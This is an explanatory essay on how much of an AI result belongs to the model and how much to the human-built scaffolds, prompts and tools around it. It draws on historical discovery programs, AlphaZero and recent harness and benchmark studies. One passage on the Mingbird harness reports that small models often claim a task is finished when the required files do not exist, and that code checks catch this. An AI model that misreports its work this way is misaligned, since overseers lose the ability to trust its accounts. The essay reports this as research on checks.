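# Human-built task pipelines in AI achievements: how much of the result belongs to the model?

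## What is a scaffold, and when does it hold the solution?

A scaffold is everything that people put around a trained model to make it do a task: prompts, tools, memory, the code that fixes the order of the steps, and the rules for choosing among the model's outputs. Many well-known AI results in programming, mathematics, puzzles, video games and science come from a model working inside a scaffold. Some critics argue that these scaffolds contain much of the solution, so part of the achievement belongs to the people who designed them. Whether this is true can vary from one result to another, because scaffolds range from a few lines of code that would work for almost any task to long pipelines that experts built for one competition.

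### Models, prompts and harnesses

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers set its internal parameters by training it on a very large body of text. The software usually draws each token at random from the probable ones, so the same prompt can give different answers. People use this by sampling many answers and keeping the one that passes a test or the one that turns up most often. Any such procedure for generating, checking and choosing answers after training is called a test-time strategy.

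A reasoning model has gone through a further stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which it learns from reward instead of from examples to copy. Developers give it problems with checkable answers, have it write out long working before each answer, and adjust its parameters to make the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely.

Techniques that began in scaffolds have moved into models. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its benchmark of small interactive games without instructions, describes how this happened with step-by-step reasoning. Outside researchers first built it into a scaffold around GPT-3, then OpenAI built an internal version and finally sold the result as a model, o1. A bare model, one that answers a prompt with nothing around it beyond the interface, may therefore contain what used to be scaffolding. It may also run tools behind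 the interface, where customers cannot see them.

Engineers often say "harness" where others say "scaffold". Some writers use "scaffold" for what exists before a run starts and "harness" for the code that operates during it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two overlap, because the running code keeps rebuilding the prompts and tool lists. How much the builders knew about the task matters more than this distinction when assigning credit.

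At one end of the range, a general-purpose harness gives a model a loop, tools and memory, but no instructions specific to the task. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research harness for programming, does this in roughly 100 lines of code. The model writes a command, the code runs it and appends the output to the conversation, and this repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on cost or steps. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven such systems, notes that Mini-SWE-Agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, fall in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. The developers reported these scores themselves, using different models at different dates, so the comparison shows only that a very small harness can work.

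The bespoke pipeline is at the other end, where people who know a task, or a narrow family of tasks, choose the steps. The nearest term in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* is "workflow", a system in which code sets the steps in advance, whereas in an "agent" the model directs its own process. Agentless, a bug-fixing system, puts every bug through the same three stages: locate the fault, write a repair, and validate it. Barbaste and colleagues cite it as competitive with agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of software bugs.

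Whether a system is an agent or a workflow does not settle how much of the solution people supplied. According to de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, an agent harness needs a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. A system can meet all four conditions and still carry a page of expert strategy in its prompt. Labels do not help much either. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds across about eight benchmarks, remark that many "specialist" scaffolds are quite general in design. Scaffolds do affect scores. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved a single model's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points on a benchmark of everyday research questions.

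### Where human problem-solving can enter

A designer can put problem-solving into a system at seven points.

- The representation of the problem. Someone decides what the model sees and in what form. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, object that standard planning benchmarks describe each problem in English sentences that match the required formal code line for line. A more natural description, such as "10,000 blocks, the even-numbered ones in one stack", expands into tens of thousands of lines, and there the translation itself becomes a problem.
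- Its decomposition, the division of the task into smaller steps. Anthropic recommends chains of prompts precisely because they make each call to the model an easier task. The gain can be large: Qwen2.5-Coder, an older open model, translated 30% of 100-block problems correctly in one go and 100% once code written by Jiang's team fed it one sentence at a time.
- Strategy written into prompts. An instruction to "try small cases first" would suit many problems. An instruction to look for the hidden key in the upper left corner would suit one.
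- Tools that do the hard step. In LLM+P, a system that *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) describes, the model turns a problem into a formal language, a conventional planning program finds the plan, and the model turns the plan back into English.
- Control flow: which step follows which, when to retry, when to give up, and whether to call the model at all.
- Selection among outputs. A scaffold may generate thousands of candidates and keep one. If designers wrote the filter from their own knowledge of what good answers look like, the filter supplies part of the answer. A majority vote needs much less knowledge of the task.
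- Intervention during a run. People restart a stuck system, repair a tool, drop a hint or pick the run they report. Little of this shows in the published code.

Some of these points apply even to a sparse harness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an ideal harness that leaves all reasoning to the model and never second-guesses its outputs. But de Macedo's fourth condition calls for checks that don't rely on the model's own account, and someone has to decide what to check for.

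Developers can also prepare a model for a specific task through training, even when the scaffold holds none of the solution. They can generate huge numbers of similar problems, keep the solutions that pass a checker and train the model on them. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that this happened, by design or by accident, with its two earlier puzzle sets. During one test, a Gemini 3 model used the puzzles' own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt contained neither the code nor the name of the benchmark.

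### An invented example: the exam timetable

Suppose a college must schedule exams for 400 courses in as few time slots as possible, without giving any student two exams at once. Mathematicians treat this as graph colouring. Draw a point for each course and a line between any two courses that share a student, then give each point a colour, standing for a slot, so that joined points have different colours. If Algebra clashes with Biology, Biology with Chemistry, Chemistry with Drama, Drama with Economics and Economics with Algebra, the courses form a ring and need three slots, because alternating two slots would put Algebra and Economics in the same one. Five courses are easy to schedule by hand, but nobody knows a fast method that finds the fewest slots for every large graph, so with 400 courses most of the difficulty is in choosing a method.

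If the college announces that an AI has solved its timetable, what this would show about the AI depends on how the work was divided between the AI and people. That division is a matter of degree.

1. People wrote a program that builds the graph from enrolment records and colours it, and the model copies the course names from an e-mail into the input form. Success shows that the model can copy names. A short script could take its place and the timetable would come out the same.
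2. The program remains, but the model now receives the registrar's letters and the class lists and must write out the graph itself. Success shows that it can read untidy documents and translate them exactly, which may be hard in its own right. People still had the idea of treating exams as points to colour, and their program still does the search.
3. People remove the program and put its method in the prompt: take the course with the most clashes, give it the earliest free slot, continue down the list. A script rejects any timetable with a clash, and the scaffold samples up to fifty attempts. Success shows that the model can carry out a long procedure that someone else devised, at least once in fifty tries.
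4. The prompt now contains only the requirement. The model has a programming tool and the checking script, and it writes a colouring program of its own. Here the model has recognised what sort of problem it faces and chosen the method. Since exam timetabling is a stock textbook illustration of graph colouring, it may have recalled the connection from training. That is still more than it did in any earlier version.
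5. The college adds an awkward rule, say that one examiner can attend only when the ferry runs, and withdraws the checking script. A general-purpose harness passes on the request in the registrar's own words. Success shows that the model can adapt a known method and judge for itself whether the result will do. It would take further successes, with the same harness on hospital rotas or freight, to show anything about unfamiliar tasks in general.

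Planning research has a real example similar to the version in which the model only writes out the graph. Jiang and colleagues gave three models problems about rearranging stacks of blocks. When the models had to produce the plan themselves, all three fell to 20% accuracy or lower at 30 blocks. When they only had to state the problem in a formal language for a planning program, Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 100% up to 100 blocks. The researchers also supplied the formal description of the permitted moves. Because the planning program ran out of time on larger problems, they compared the model's file with a correct one and counted a perfect match as a solved problem. The 100% therefore measures translation, and it would be wrong to report that the model solves 100-block problems.

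The diagram of a system does not always show which part did the work, though. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) examines the reasoning that models write before they hand a problem to a solver, and describes models working on the solution themselves when their job was to translate the problem. In the timetable example, such a model might colour the graph in its own working and pass the program a finished answer. Someone who looked only at the diagram would then give the model too little credit.

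### The objection and its premises

The smuggled-intelligence objection claims that a system's success rests on problem-solving that its designers did in advance and built into it. Its main modern source is Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. If an engineer studies a test question, finds the solution and writes it down as a program, Chollet argues, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, applies the same reasoning to scaffolds. Its official scores exclude harnesses because they should not measure the human intelligence that went into a system built for the benchmark. Set out in full, the argument runs:

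1. Success at the task depends on certain hard steps of problem-solving.
2. In the system at issue, people performed those steps beforehand and wrote the outcome into the scaffold.
3. The steps left to the model were easy, in the sense that many systems with no particular ability at the task could have done them.
4. Success is evidence of problem-solving ability only in whoever or whatever performed the hard steps.
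5. So the success is evidence about the designers and says little about the model.

The first premise fails for tasks made up of a thousand easy steps, where the difficulty is completing them all without losing track. Such a task has no single hard step that a designer could have taken over. Premises 2 and 3 are factual claims that have to be checked for each system. The fourth is the main philosophical claim. Chollet grants that a score on the task is the right measure if the task is all anyone wants, so a college that needs only a timetable can ignore the question of credit. Human experts also use methods that other people discovered, and a defender of the model might cite this in its favour. But a student who sees that an exam schedule is a graph-colouring problem has taken a step that a student who is given the graph has not. The comparison with people therefore supports crediting the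 model only for the steps it took.

People arguing over particular systems often confuse three claims: that people helped, that the help was specific to the task, and that the help was the hard part. The first is true of every working system. Anthropic's engineers found that their coding agent kept making mistakes with relative file paths, so they changed the tool to require absolute ones. This stopped the mistakes, but it didn't fix any of the bugs the agent was working on.

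Task-specific help can contribute just as little. A tool that opens the college's peculiar spreadsheet format is useless anywhere else and contributes nothing to the colouring. General help, on the other hand, can be the hard part of the solution. The planning program in LLM+P accepts any problem written in its formal language, and it performs the whole search. Specific help limits what a result implies about other tasks, but the designers get credit for the solution only if they contributed the hard part.

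Which part is hard depends partly on the model. In *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?*, Jung and Son (2026) built a player for a noisy version of the game Battleship in layers and measured what each layer added over 54 games. The player won 50.0% of games with only a running estimate of where the ships lay. Adding a hand-built planning layer raised this to 74.1% without calling a language model. (Jung and Son describe the 95% intervals around these two figures as non-overlapping, but their own table shows a slight overlap, from 61.1% to 62.9%.) The complete version added more human-written rules, called a small language model on 4.3% of turns, and won 53.7% of games. Almost all the credit for that system's playing strength belongs to Jung and Son.

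Yet GPT-5 mini, a mid-sized reasoning model, won 77.8% with none of these layers. The stronger model could do for itself the planning that people had written for the small one. An experimenter can look for the hard part of a task by removing pieces of the scaffold, but a collapse in the score proves only that the missing piece was necessary. A model with no way to submit its answer also scores zero, even if it can solve the problem.

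## What did critics say of earlier programs whose designers supplied the key idea?

The smuggled-intelligence objection is older than language models. From the 1970s to the 1990s, critics raised it against programs that rediscovered scientific laws, matched analogies or explored mathematics. Most of these programs are simple enough to follow step by step, so a reader can see what the designers supplied and what they left to the program.

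### BACON and Kepler's third law

From 1978, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Zytkow and Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, developed a series of programs called BACON. BACON searched tables of measurements for formulas that held throughout. Its builders wrote that its processes "actually make scientific discoveries". Heeffer quotes and disputes this claim in *Models of Scientific Discovery*.

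One of the laws BACON rediscovered was Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which links a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, P. The table below gives D and P for three planets, using the Earth's distance and year as units.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
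| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

Three rules are enough to find Kepler's law that the square of a planet's period (P) is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun (D). If two quantities rise together, the program computes their ratio. If one rises while the other falls, it computes their product. If a quantity is the same for every planet, within a tolerance for small errors, the program reports it as a law. D and P rise together, so the program first computes D/P. This falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two to get D²/P. That rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these to get D³/P², which is constant within the tolerance.

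Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, objected that the hard part was over by the time a program received its data. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of reading them, and he compared the planets' orbits with musical harmonies and nested geometric solids before he found the law. Someone who gives a program one column of distances and one of periods has already told it which two quantities matter. Chalmers and his co-authors called this "20-20 hindsight".

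The details of BACON's inputs support the critics. Heeffer reports that the first version worked on three invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27, and that its builders admitted choosing these numbers to fit Kepler's law exactly. A later version used realistic distances for six planets but replaced the periods with a slope calculated from the planets' angles. Heeffer found no table of such values in the book where Kepler announced the law.

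BACON's treatment of refraction, the bending of light as it passes from one material to another, is an even clearer case. Under the law of refraction, the sines of the light's angles in the two materials stay in a fixed ratio. Langley's team gave one version of the program the sines instead of the angles, and wrote that they "simply told the system to examine the sines". The next version received the lengths of two sides of a triangle, whose ratio is the sine. For centuries, scholars relied on a table from Ptolemy's *Optics* that lists angles: 10° in air becomes 8° in water, 20° becomes 15.5°, 30° becomes 22.5°. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer shows that a quadratic formula fits the whole table perfectly, so a program that looked for patterns in it could have found the wrong law.

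The builders had a partial answer to the charge that people had to remove every useless variable beforehand. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* lists discovering and ignoring irrelevant variables among that version's abilities. But the program could not add to its table a variable that nobody had thought to measure.

People also chose the kind of formula to look for. Heeffer points out that P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 0.6 fits the three invented planets as exactly as Kepler's law does, and concludes that the designers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a quadratic has three adjustable coefficients, enough to fit any three planets at different distances, while Kepler's formula has only one. A fourth planet at distance 16 would distinguish the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. Still, people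 restricted the rules in the example to building only products and ratios.

The remaining step is easier for a computer than for people. A computer could try every formula of the form Dᵃ/Pᵇ, with a and b running from 1 to 3, and find the law among nine candidates. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people equivalent data without telling them what the numbers measured. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came close. Kepler looked for a relation between distance and period for many years before he found it in 1618, so choosing those two variables cannot have been his only difficulty.

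The objection refutes the claim that BACON repeated Kepler's discovery, but it does not show that finding a formula in two columns of numbers is trivial or that a program that can do so is useless. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes this distinction when it applies the 1992 argument to current research. It calls solving well-specified problems the "easy" part of science but grants that algorithms for such problems are useful and even essential. One of its examples is working out the three-dimensional structure of proteins, where algorithms are useful because biologists discover new protein sequences much faster than experiments can determine their structures.

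### The Structure-Mapping Engine

Chalmers and his co-authors made a parallel case against the Structure-Mapping Engine, or SME, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. SME takes two descriptions, each a list of statements in a formal notation, and works out which parts correspond. Suppose the first describes the solar system: the sun attracts the planet, the sun is heavier than the planet, and together these facts cause the planet to revolve around the sun. The second states only that a nucleus attracts an electron and is heavier than the electron. SME goes through four steps:

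1. It pairs statements that use the same term, such as "attracts" with "attracts".
2. It rejects any set of pairs that would match one object with two others, or match two statements without matching the things they are about.
3. Among the sets that remain, it prefers those in which many relations are connected to one another.
4. It carries over whatever the second description lacks. Here that produces the guess that the electron revolves around the nucleus.

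Before SME starts, someone has to describe the atom and the solar system in matching terms. This involves many choices, some of them arbitrary, and the 1992 paper argues that the program is highly sensitive to them. It says the descriptions in every published example had just the right form for the analogy to work. It also claims that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought "even in principle". If so, SME's designers could not defend the program by promising that a separate module would one day write the descriptions.

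Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, agreed that it matters how far people tailor a description to the desired result. They noted that "the ball is red" can be coded either as a property called "red" or as a colour whose value is red, and that the choice affects the matching. But they denied that their program SME depended on tailored input. They said its descriptions usually contained irrelevant facts and misleading matches, some were very large, and in several projects other programs had computed many of the descriptions.

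Their main example is PHINEAS, a program that learned physical theories by analogy and used SME as a component. PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its store of explained examples and found one in which flowing liquid evens out two pressures. SME matched the two cases, with temperature in place of pressure. PHINEAS then proposed a new process, which amounted to heat flow, and worked out details such as what the heat might flow through.

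PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim that nobody can separate matching from building descriptions, because its matching program was a separate module that helped build a new description. It is weaker evidence against the charge about human input, because the description of the brick already singled out temperature as the thing to explain, much as BACON's table singled out distance and period.

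The critics' own program is open to a similar charge. Copycat, by Melanie Mitchell and Hofstadter, solves puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Unlike SME, it builds its descriptions of the letter strings as it runs, and its description of one string depends on the strings it is compared with. But it builds them using many small pieces of code, called codelets, that its designers wrote in advance for this kind of puzzle. The designers also limited the program to letters, which avoids most of the difficulties of perception. Copycat shows that a program can choose among descriptions within a vocabulary that people gave it.

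Morrison and Dietrich (1995), in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, argued that the designers of SME and Copycat were trying to explain different things. When someone hears that an atom is like the solar system, they have to work out what corresponds to what. SME models this kind of understanding, so its designers could legitimately supply the two descriptions. But when Rutherford came up with the comparison, nobody had told him which two things to compare or how to describe them. Copycat's designers wanted to explain how such descriptions arise. Morrison and Dietrich therefore judged the hindsight charge unfair to SME but apt for BACON, because BACON's builders had claimed discovery. They also blamed Gentner for part of the confusion, since her papers had not made clear whether the theory covered making analogies or only understanding them.

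Their distinction seems right, and it applies to more than analogy. Whether hand-written input is a problem depends on the claim being made. The objection doesn't undermine a result showing that SME finds correspondences between given descriptions, but SME would need to write its own descriptions to support a claim that it notices analogies in the world.

### AM and EURISKO

AM, which Douglas Lenat built in the mid-1970s, is a harder case because nobody gave it a table containing the answer. According to Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, the program started with about a hundred incomplete concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept a list of tasks and ranked them by the reasons for doing each one. For example, it might add the task of looking for a generalisation of prime numbers because primes had proved useful. Lenat reported that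 in about an hour AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts and theorems, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes. AM proposed its theorems as conjectures and did not prove them.

Ritchie and Hanna (1984) tried to establish how Lenat's program AM had made its discoveries. They concluded that its techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and used it as an example of a wider problem with large AI programs whose theoretical content nobody states clearly. Lenat disputed many of their detailed points, but he admitted some sloppiness in his original account and agreed that reporting should be better. Their criticism shows that readers could not tell how much the heuristics had contributed, so any division of credit is a guess, but it does not show that Lenat had put the discoveries into AM.

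Lenat at first thought AM's power came from its heuristics, and he blamed its eventual lack of progress on its inability to invent new ones. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which he later wrote with Brown, argued that much of the success came from LISP, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. LISP has mathematical roots, and many mathematical ideas are very short when written in it, so a small random-looking change to one of these definitions often produces another meaningful idea.

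The path to numbers illustrates this. A LISP definition of equality for two lists can require that their first items be equal and that the rest of the lists pass the same test. Deleting the requirement about first items leaves a test of whether the lists have the same length. Lists of the same length have a number in common, so a single deletion leads from equality to counting. In a language with longer and more intricate definitions, most deletions would have produced nonsense.

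This explanation supports part of the objection. People had supplied a representation in which valuable ideas were close together, and without it the same heuristics might have found little. But nobody had worked out the route from equality to counting and given it to AM, and the designers of LISP were not thinking of AM. The program did search, though in a space unusually well suited to it. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, notes that AM's early promise went unfulfilled and that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

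Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could also change its own heuristics. In AM each heuristic had been a large block of LISP code, which small changes usually broke. Lenat designed a new language that spread each heuristic over dozens of labelled slots, so that small changes would again tend to make sense. People had to engineer the good fit between language and subject that had been partly luck in AM.

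EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design a space fleet within a budget and a long set of rules. Lenat won the 1981 national tournament with a fleet that he and the program had developed together. It consisted mostly of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, which other players had not thought worth building. The organisers changed the rules for the following year, and he won again.

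Lenat reviewed the results at intervals throughout, removing heuristics he considered invalid and rewarding those he liked. In his 1983 account he gave himself the larger share of the credit and added that neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone. He was not an experienced player, so the strange fleet probably didn't come from his own knowledge of the game. But his choices directed the search, and his division of the credit is an estimate, since he reported no comparison with runs without his intervention.

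### AlphaZero and the robot hand

By the late 2010s machine learning had replaced most hand-written heuristics, and the dispute shifted to how much people had built into learning systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. DeepMind said it started "tabula rasa", with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, disputed this description in his 2018 paper *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. AlphaZero's designers had built in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead by exploring promising sequences of moves and recording how they turn out. They also chose a type of neural network suited to patterns on a grid and supplied the rules, which let the program predict exactly what each move would do. Marcus concluded that AlphaZero was evidence for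 combining learning with built-in structure, and that AI researchers should study which structures to build in.

Marcus is right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate, but it differs from BACON in what people supplied. Nobody gave it openings, values for the pieces or examples of good play, and the same algorithm worked for all three games. Tree search is a method for looking ahead, and AlphaZero had to learn for itself which positions are good. DeepMind's later system MuZero still used tree search, but it went further by learning to predict the consequences of moves instead of using supplied rules to look ahead. The built-in part was therefore general help, although it was important to the result.

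OpenAI's robot hand, announced in October 2019, comes closer to the older pattern. A conventional program that Herbert Kociemba had devised in the 1990s worked out which faces of the Rubik's Cube to turn. Neural networks controlled the fingers and tracked the cube's position, and in the main experiments sensors inside a special cube measured the angles of its faces. The announcement was titled "Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand", and many readers took it to mean that a neural network had learned to solve the puzzle. Marcus complained publicly that the presentation was misleading.

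OpenAI had disclosed its use of Kociemba's method and explained that its research was about dexterity. By that measure the result was impressive, because networks trained entirely in simulation could control a real five-fingered hand. The hand completed the cube in about 60% of attempts from moderate scrambles and 20% from the hardest ones. Choosing the turns was an old, solved problem that did not require a neural network. As with SME, the fair verdict depends on the claim, and the experiment supports a claim about handling objects but not one about solving puzzles. Some later systems for olympiad geometry also pair a neural network with a conventional symbolic program, but there the conventional program does much of the reasoning that the contest tests.

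### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a very different conclusion from the same history. His March 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which helps for a while and satisfies them. Later, progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from general methods that can use more and more computing power, above all search and learning. He expects this pattern to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper.

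His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go gives even stronger evidence. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and beat that version 100 games to none.

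The essay understates how much human knowledge went into Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov. Besides searching, Deep Blue judged positions by thousands of features that its engineers had built in and tuned with help from grandmasters. Search itself is also a human idea that somebody has to build in. Sutton accepts this, since he recommends building in general methods of discovery and leaving out the discoveries themselves. He and Marcus disagree less about AlphaZero than their conclusions suggest, because both recognise that people supplied the search and the learning method. Marcus takes this as a reason to look for more structure worth building in, while Sutton mainly stresses that specific knowledge of Go turned out to be unnecessary.

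Sutton also gives no date for his prediction, so a bespoke system may remain the best available for years without refuting him. His most striking cases are games, which a computer can practice millions of times, learning the exact result of each round. In a field with little data and slow experiments, cheaper computation may not replace expert knowledge as quickly.

Sutton's essay is a forecast about which methods will work best, and it does not settle who deserves credit for an existing system. Jung and Son still deserve most of the credit for their Battleship player, even though a stronger model could do without their planning layer, as Sutton would have predicted.

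## How can the human share of a result be measured?

Lenat could only estimate his share of the credit for EURISKO's victories. With a language model in a scaffold, researchers can instead remove part of the scaffold, replace the model, change the tasks, or record each time a person steps in. These experiments show how much a result depends on one part of a system. Someone still has to inspect that part to see whether it contains human problem-solving or just keeps the software running.

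### Removing part of the scaffold

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest, including the model, unchanged. OpenAI used one to measure what its selection rules added to o1-ioi, a system for programming contests. Wang and Huang (2026) give a detailed example in *Mingbird*, from a harness they built for small models that run on a laptop. Such models often report that they have finished when the files they were supposed to write don't exist, so Mingbird's code checks the working folder and rejects the claim if a file is missing.

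Wang and Huang switched off five of six such checks and ran a model of nominally two billion parameters on 18 tasks, three times each. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instruction into the task text did not close the gap, which suggests that the benefit came from enforcing the instruction rather than stating it. The checks contain no answers to the tasks, so the designers contributed to the result without supplying the solutions.

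An ablation can mislead whether or not the score drops. If two checks catch the same mistake, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A large drop can have an unexpected cause. On one Mingbird task, the harness ran the same test file that the scorer later used for grading. When Wang and Huang switched off that check, the score in a single run fell from 1.0 to 0.571, because the model no longer saw which of the grader's tests it was failing.

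An ablation result also holds only for the model tested. An ablation of Jung and Son's Battleship player could not have shown that GPT-5 mini would do better without the planning layer.

### Replacing the model

A researcher can also keep the scaffold and replace the model with something that has no ability. If the score stays high, the model was not needed. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report such a case from their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download trade records page by page from a service that sometimes fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned list. Two leading models each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

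The scaffold did nearly everything. It retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed duplicates and submitted the list, while the model filled in a few blanks. The scorer was also flawed. It judged the format of the submission and the accompanying report but never compared the records with the correct ones, so invented records with a tidy report scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as the correct records. A high score for a trivial replacement for the model can therefore mean that the scaffold did the work, that the scorer does not distinguish good work from bad, or both, as in this case.

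A low score for the replacement is less informative. A program that picks words at random fails at almost any task because it cannot write a valid command, so its failure does not show that the task needed much intelligence. The most useful replacement handles the routine steps and fails only at the supposedly hard one, so the experimenter needs a hypothesis about which step is hard before starting.

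Swapping real models inside a fixed scaffold avoids this difficulty. If a weak model does as well as a strong one, the scaffold may be doing what distinguishes them. Zhang and colleagues combined the swap with three levels of scaffolding:

- At the full level, the harness makes every important decision, as described above.
- At the half level, the harness turns the pages and writes the final file, and the model decides only whether to retry or skip after a fault.
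- At the minimal level, the model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records.

Seven models completed a task with duplicate records, and each submission was compared with the correct list. With the full scaffold, all seven submitted identical, perfectly correct data. The minimal scaffold revealed differences that the full one had hidden: four models still had perfect scores, GPT-4o averaged 0.4 out of 1, and the other two scored zero.

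The other levels also had problems. At the half level, the models never chose to skip in 120 runs, so the only decision left to them did not distinguish between them. At the minimal level, the models also had to write everything out themselves, which has little to do with coping with faults. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, had retrieved about 83% of the rows at the half level but submitted an empty list at the minimal level, so its score of zero there partly reflects trouble with delivery.

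Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score can be evidence about a model only if the scaffold lets the model make the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test. They add that meeting this condition is not sufficient. Models can tie because the task is easy for all of them, and one can lead because the scaffold happens to suit it.

### New tasks and records of human help

The transfer test runs an unchanged scaffold on tasks its builders had not seen. If they had built in solutions to particular tasks, the score should fall. Wang and Huang developed their harness, Mingbird, alongside its 18 original test tasks and tuned its guard against endless repetition on one of them, so they had reason to check. With their smallest model, Mingbird scored 0.821 on those tasks, against 0.271 for the best rival harness. On 18 new tasks, it scored 0.845, against 0.327.

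That is good evidence against heavy tailoring to individual tasks. It is weaker evidence about work in general, because the same people wrote both sets of tasks and the scoring rules, and the two experiments used different versions of Mingbird.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on different subject matter in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. In their benchmark, CORE-Bench, an agent must rerun the code behind a published paper and report a result from it. The main set covers computer science, medicine and social science, and they assembled a second set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. Twelve configurations of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, scored between 85% and 97% on the main set and between 84% and 100% on the new one. With 19 tasks, each failure lowers the score by more than five points, so only a large drop would have been visible. The new tasks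 also involved rerunning code, so the results don't show whether the agents would succeed at other kinds of work.

A transfer test detects help that is specific to particular tasks, but it cannot show whether the help did the hard part. For example, LLM+P's planning program would pass even though it does the whole search. Failure is also ambiguous, because the new tasks may be harder or may arrive in a format the scaffold cannot read.

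Researchers measure human help during a run by logging interventions. In a separate experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, working with an agent in 25 of the sessions. In 19 of those, a person started the machine and the agent, and the agent did the rest. In the other six, human help ranged from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction.

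The count of 19 shows that the agent often needed no human help, but the number of interventions is a poor measure of what people contributed, because ten restarts that add no ideas count for more than one hint that contains the key idea. A log that begins with the run also omits the choice of papers, the choice of result to reproduce, and the prompt, all of which the researchers supplied in this case. The people who filled in the questionnaires had co-written the study.

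### Crossing models with scaffolds

All these tests change one thing at a time, so they cannot show whether a scaffold would matter as much to another model. A crossing runs each of several models in each of several scaffolds. Suppose two models produce these invented scores:

| | Bare | Scaffolded | Gain from the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Strong model | 70 | 75 | 5 |
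| Gain from the stronger model | 60 | 35 | |

The strong model with the scaffold scores 65 points more than the weak model without it. The scaffold's share of those points depends on which improvement is added first. If the scaffold is added first, it raises the score from 10 to 40, and the stronger model adds the remaining 35. If the stronger model is added first, it raises the score from 10 to 70, and the scaffold adds only 5.

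The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, averages each part's contribution over all possible orders of adding the parts. The scaffold gets (30 + 5)/2 = 17.5 points and the model gets (60 + 35)/2 = 47.5, which add up to the total gain of 65.

This is a tidy answer, but it does not follow from the scores alone. The two improvements are worth 30 and 60 points separately and 65 together, so 25 points overlap, meaning that either improvement alone would have gained them. The Shapley value takes half of the overlap from each side because one of Shapley's conditions is that contributors who add the same amount in every combination must receive the same share. This rule is sensible for partners dividing money, but no further experiment on the two models could show that it divides the credit correctly.

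Statisticians call this overlap an interaction. Without it, the strong model would have scored 100 in the scaffold, the scaffold would have added 30 points whichever was added first, and nobody would need to choose a rule. Because there is an interaction, the best answer depends on what one wants to know. Hiring the scaffold's designers gains 5 points for a company that already has the strong model, but 30 for a company limited to the weak one.

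The shares also depend on which weaker model is used for comparison. With an even weaker model that scored zero both bare and scaffolded, the scaffold's Shapley share would fall to 2.5 points and the strong model's would rise to 72.5, although neither the strong model nor the scaffold had changed. The strong model's bare score is the most informative number in the table for judging that model. It scores 70 without the scaffold, so at most 5 of its 75 points can depend on the scaffold's designers.

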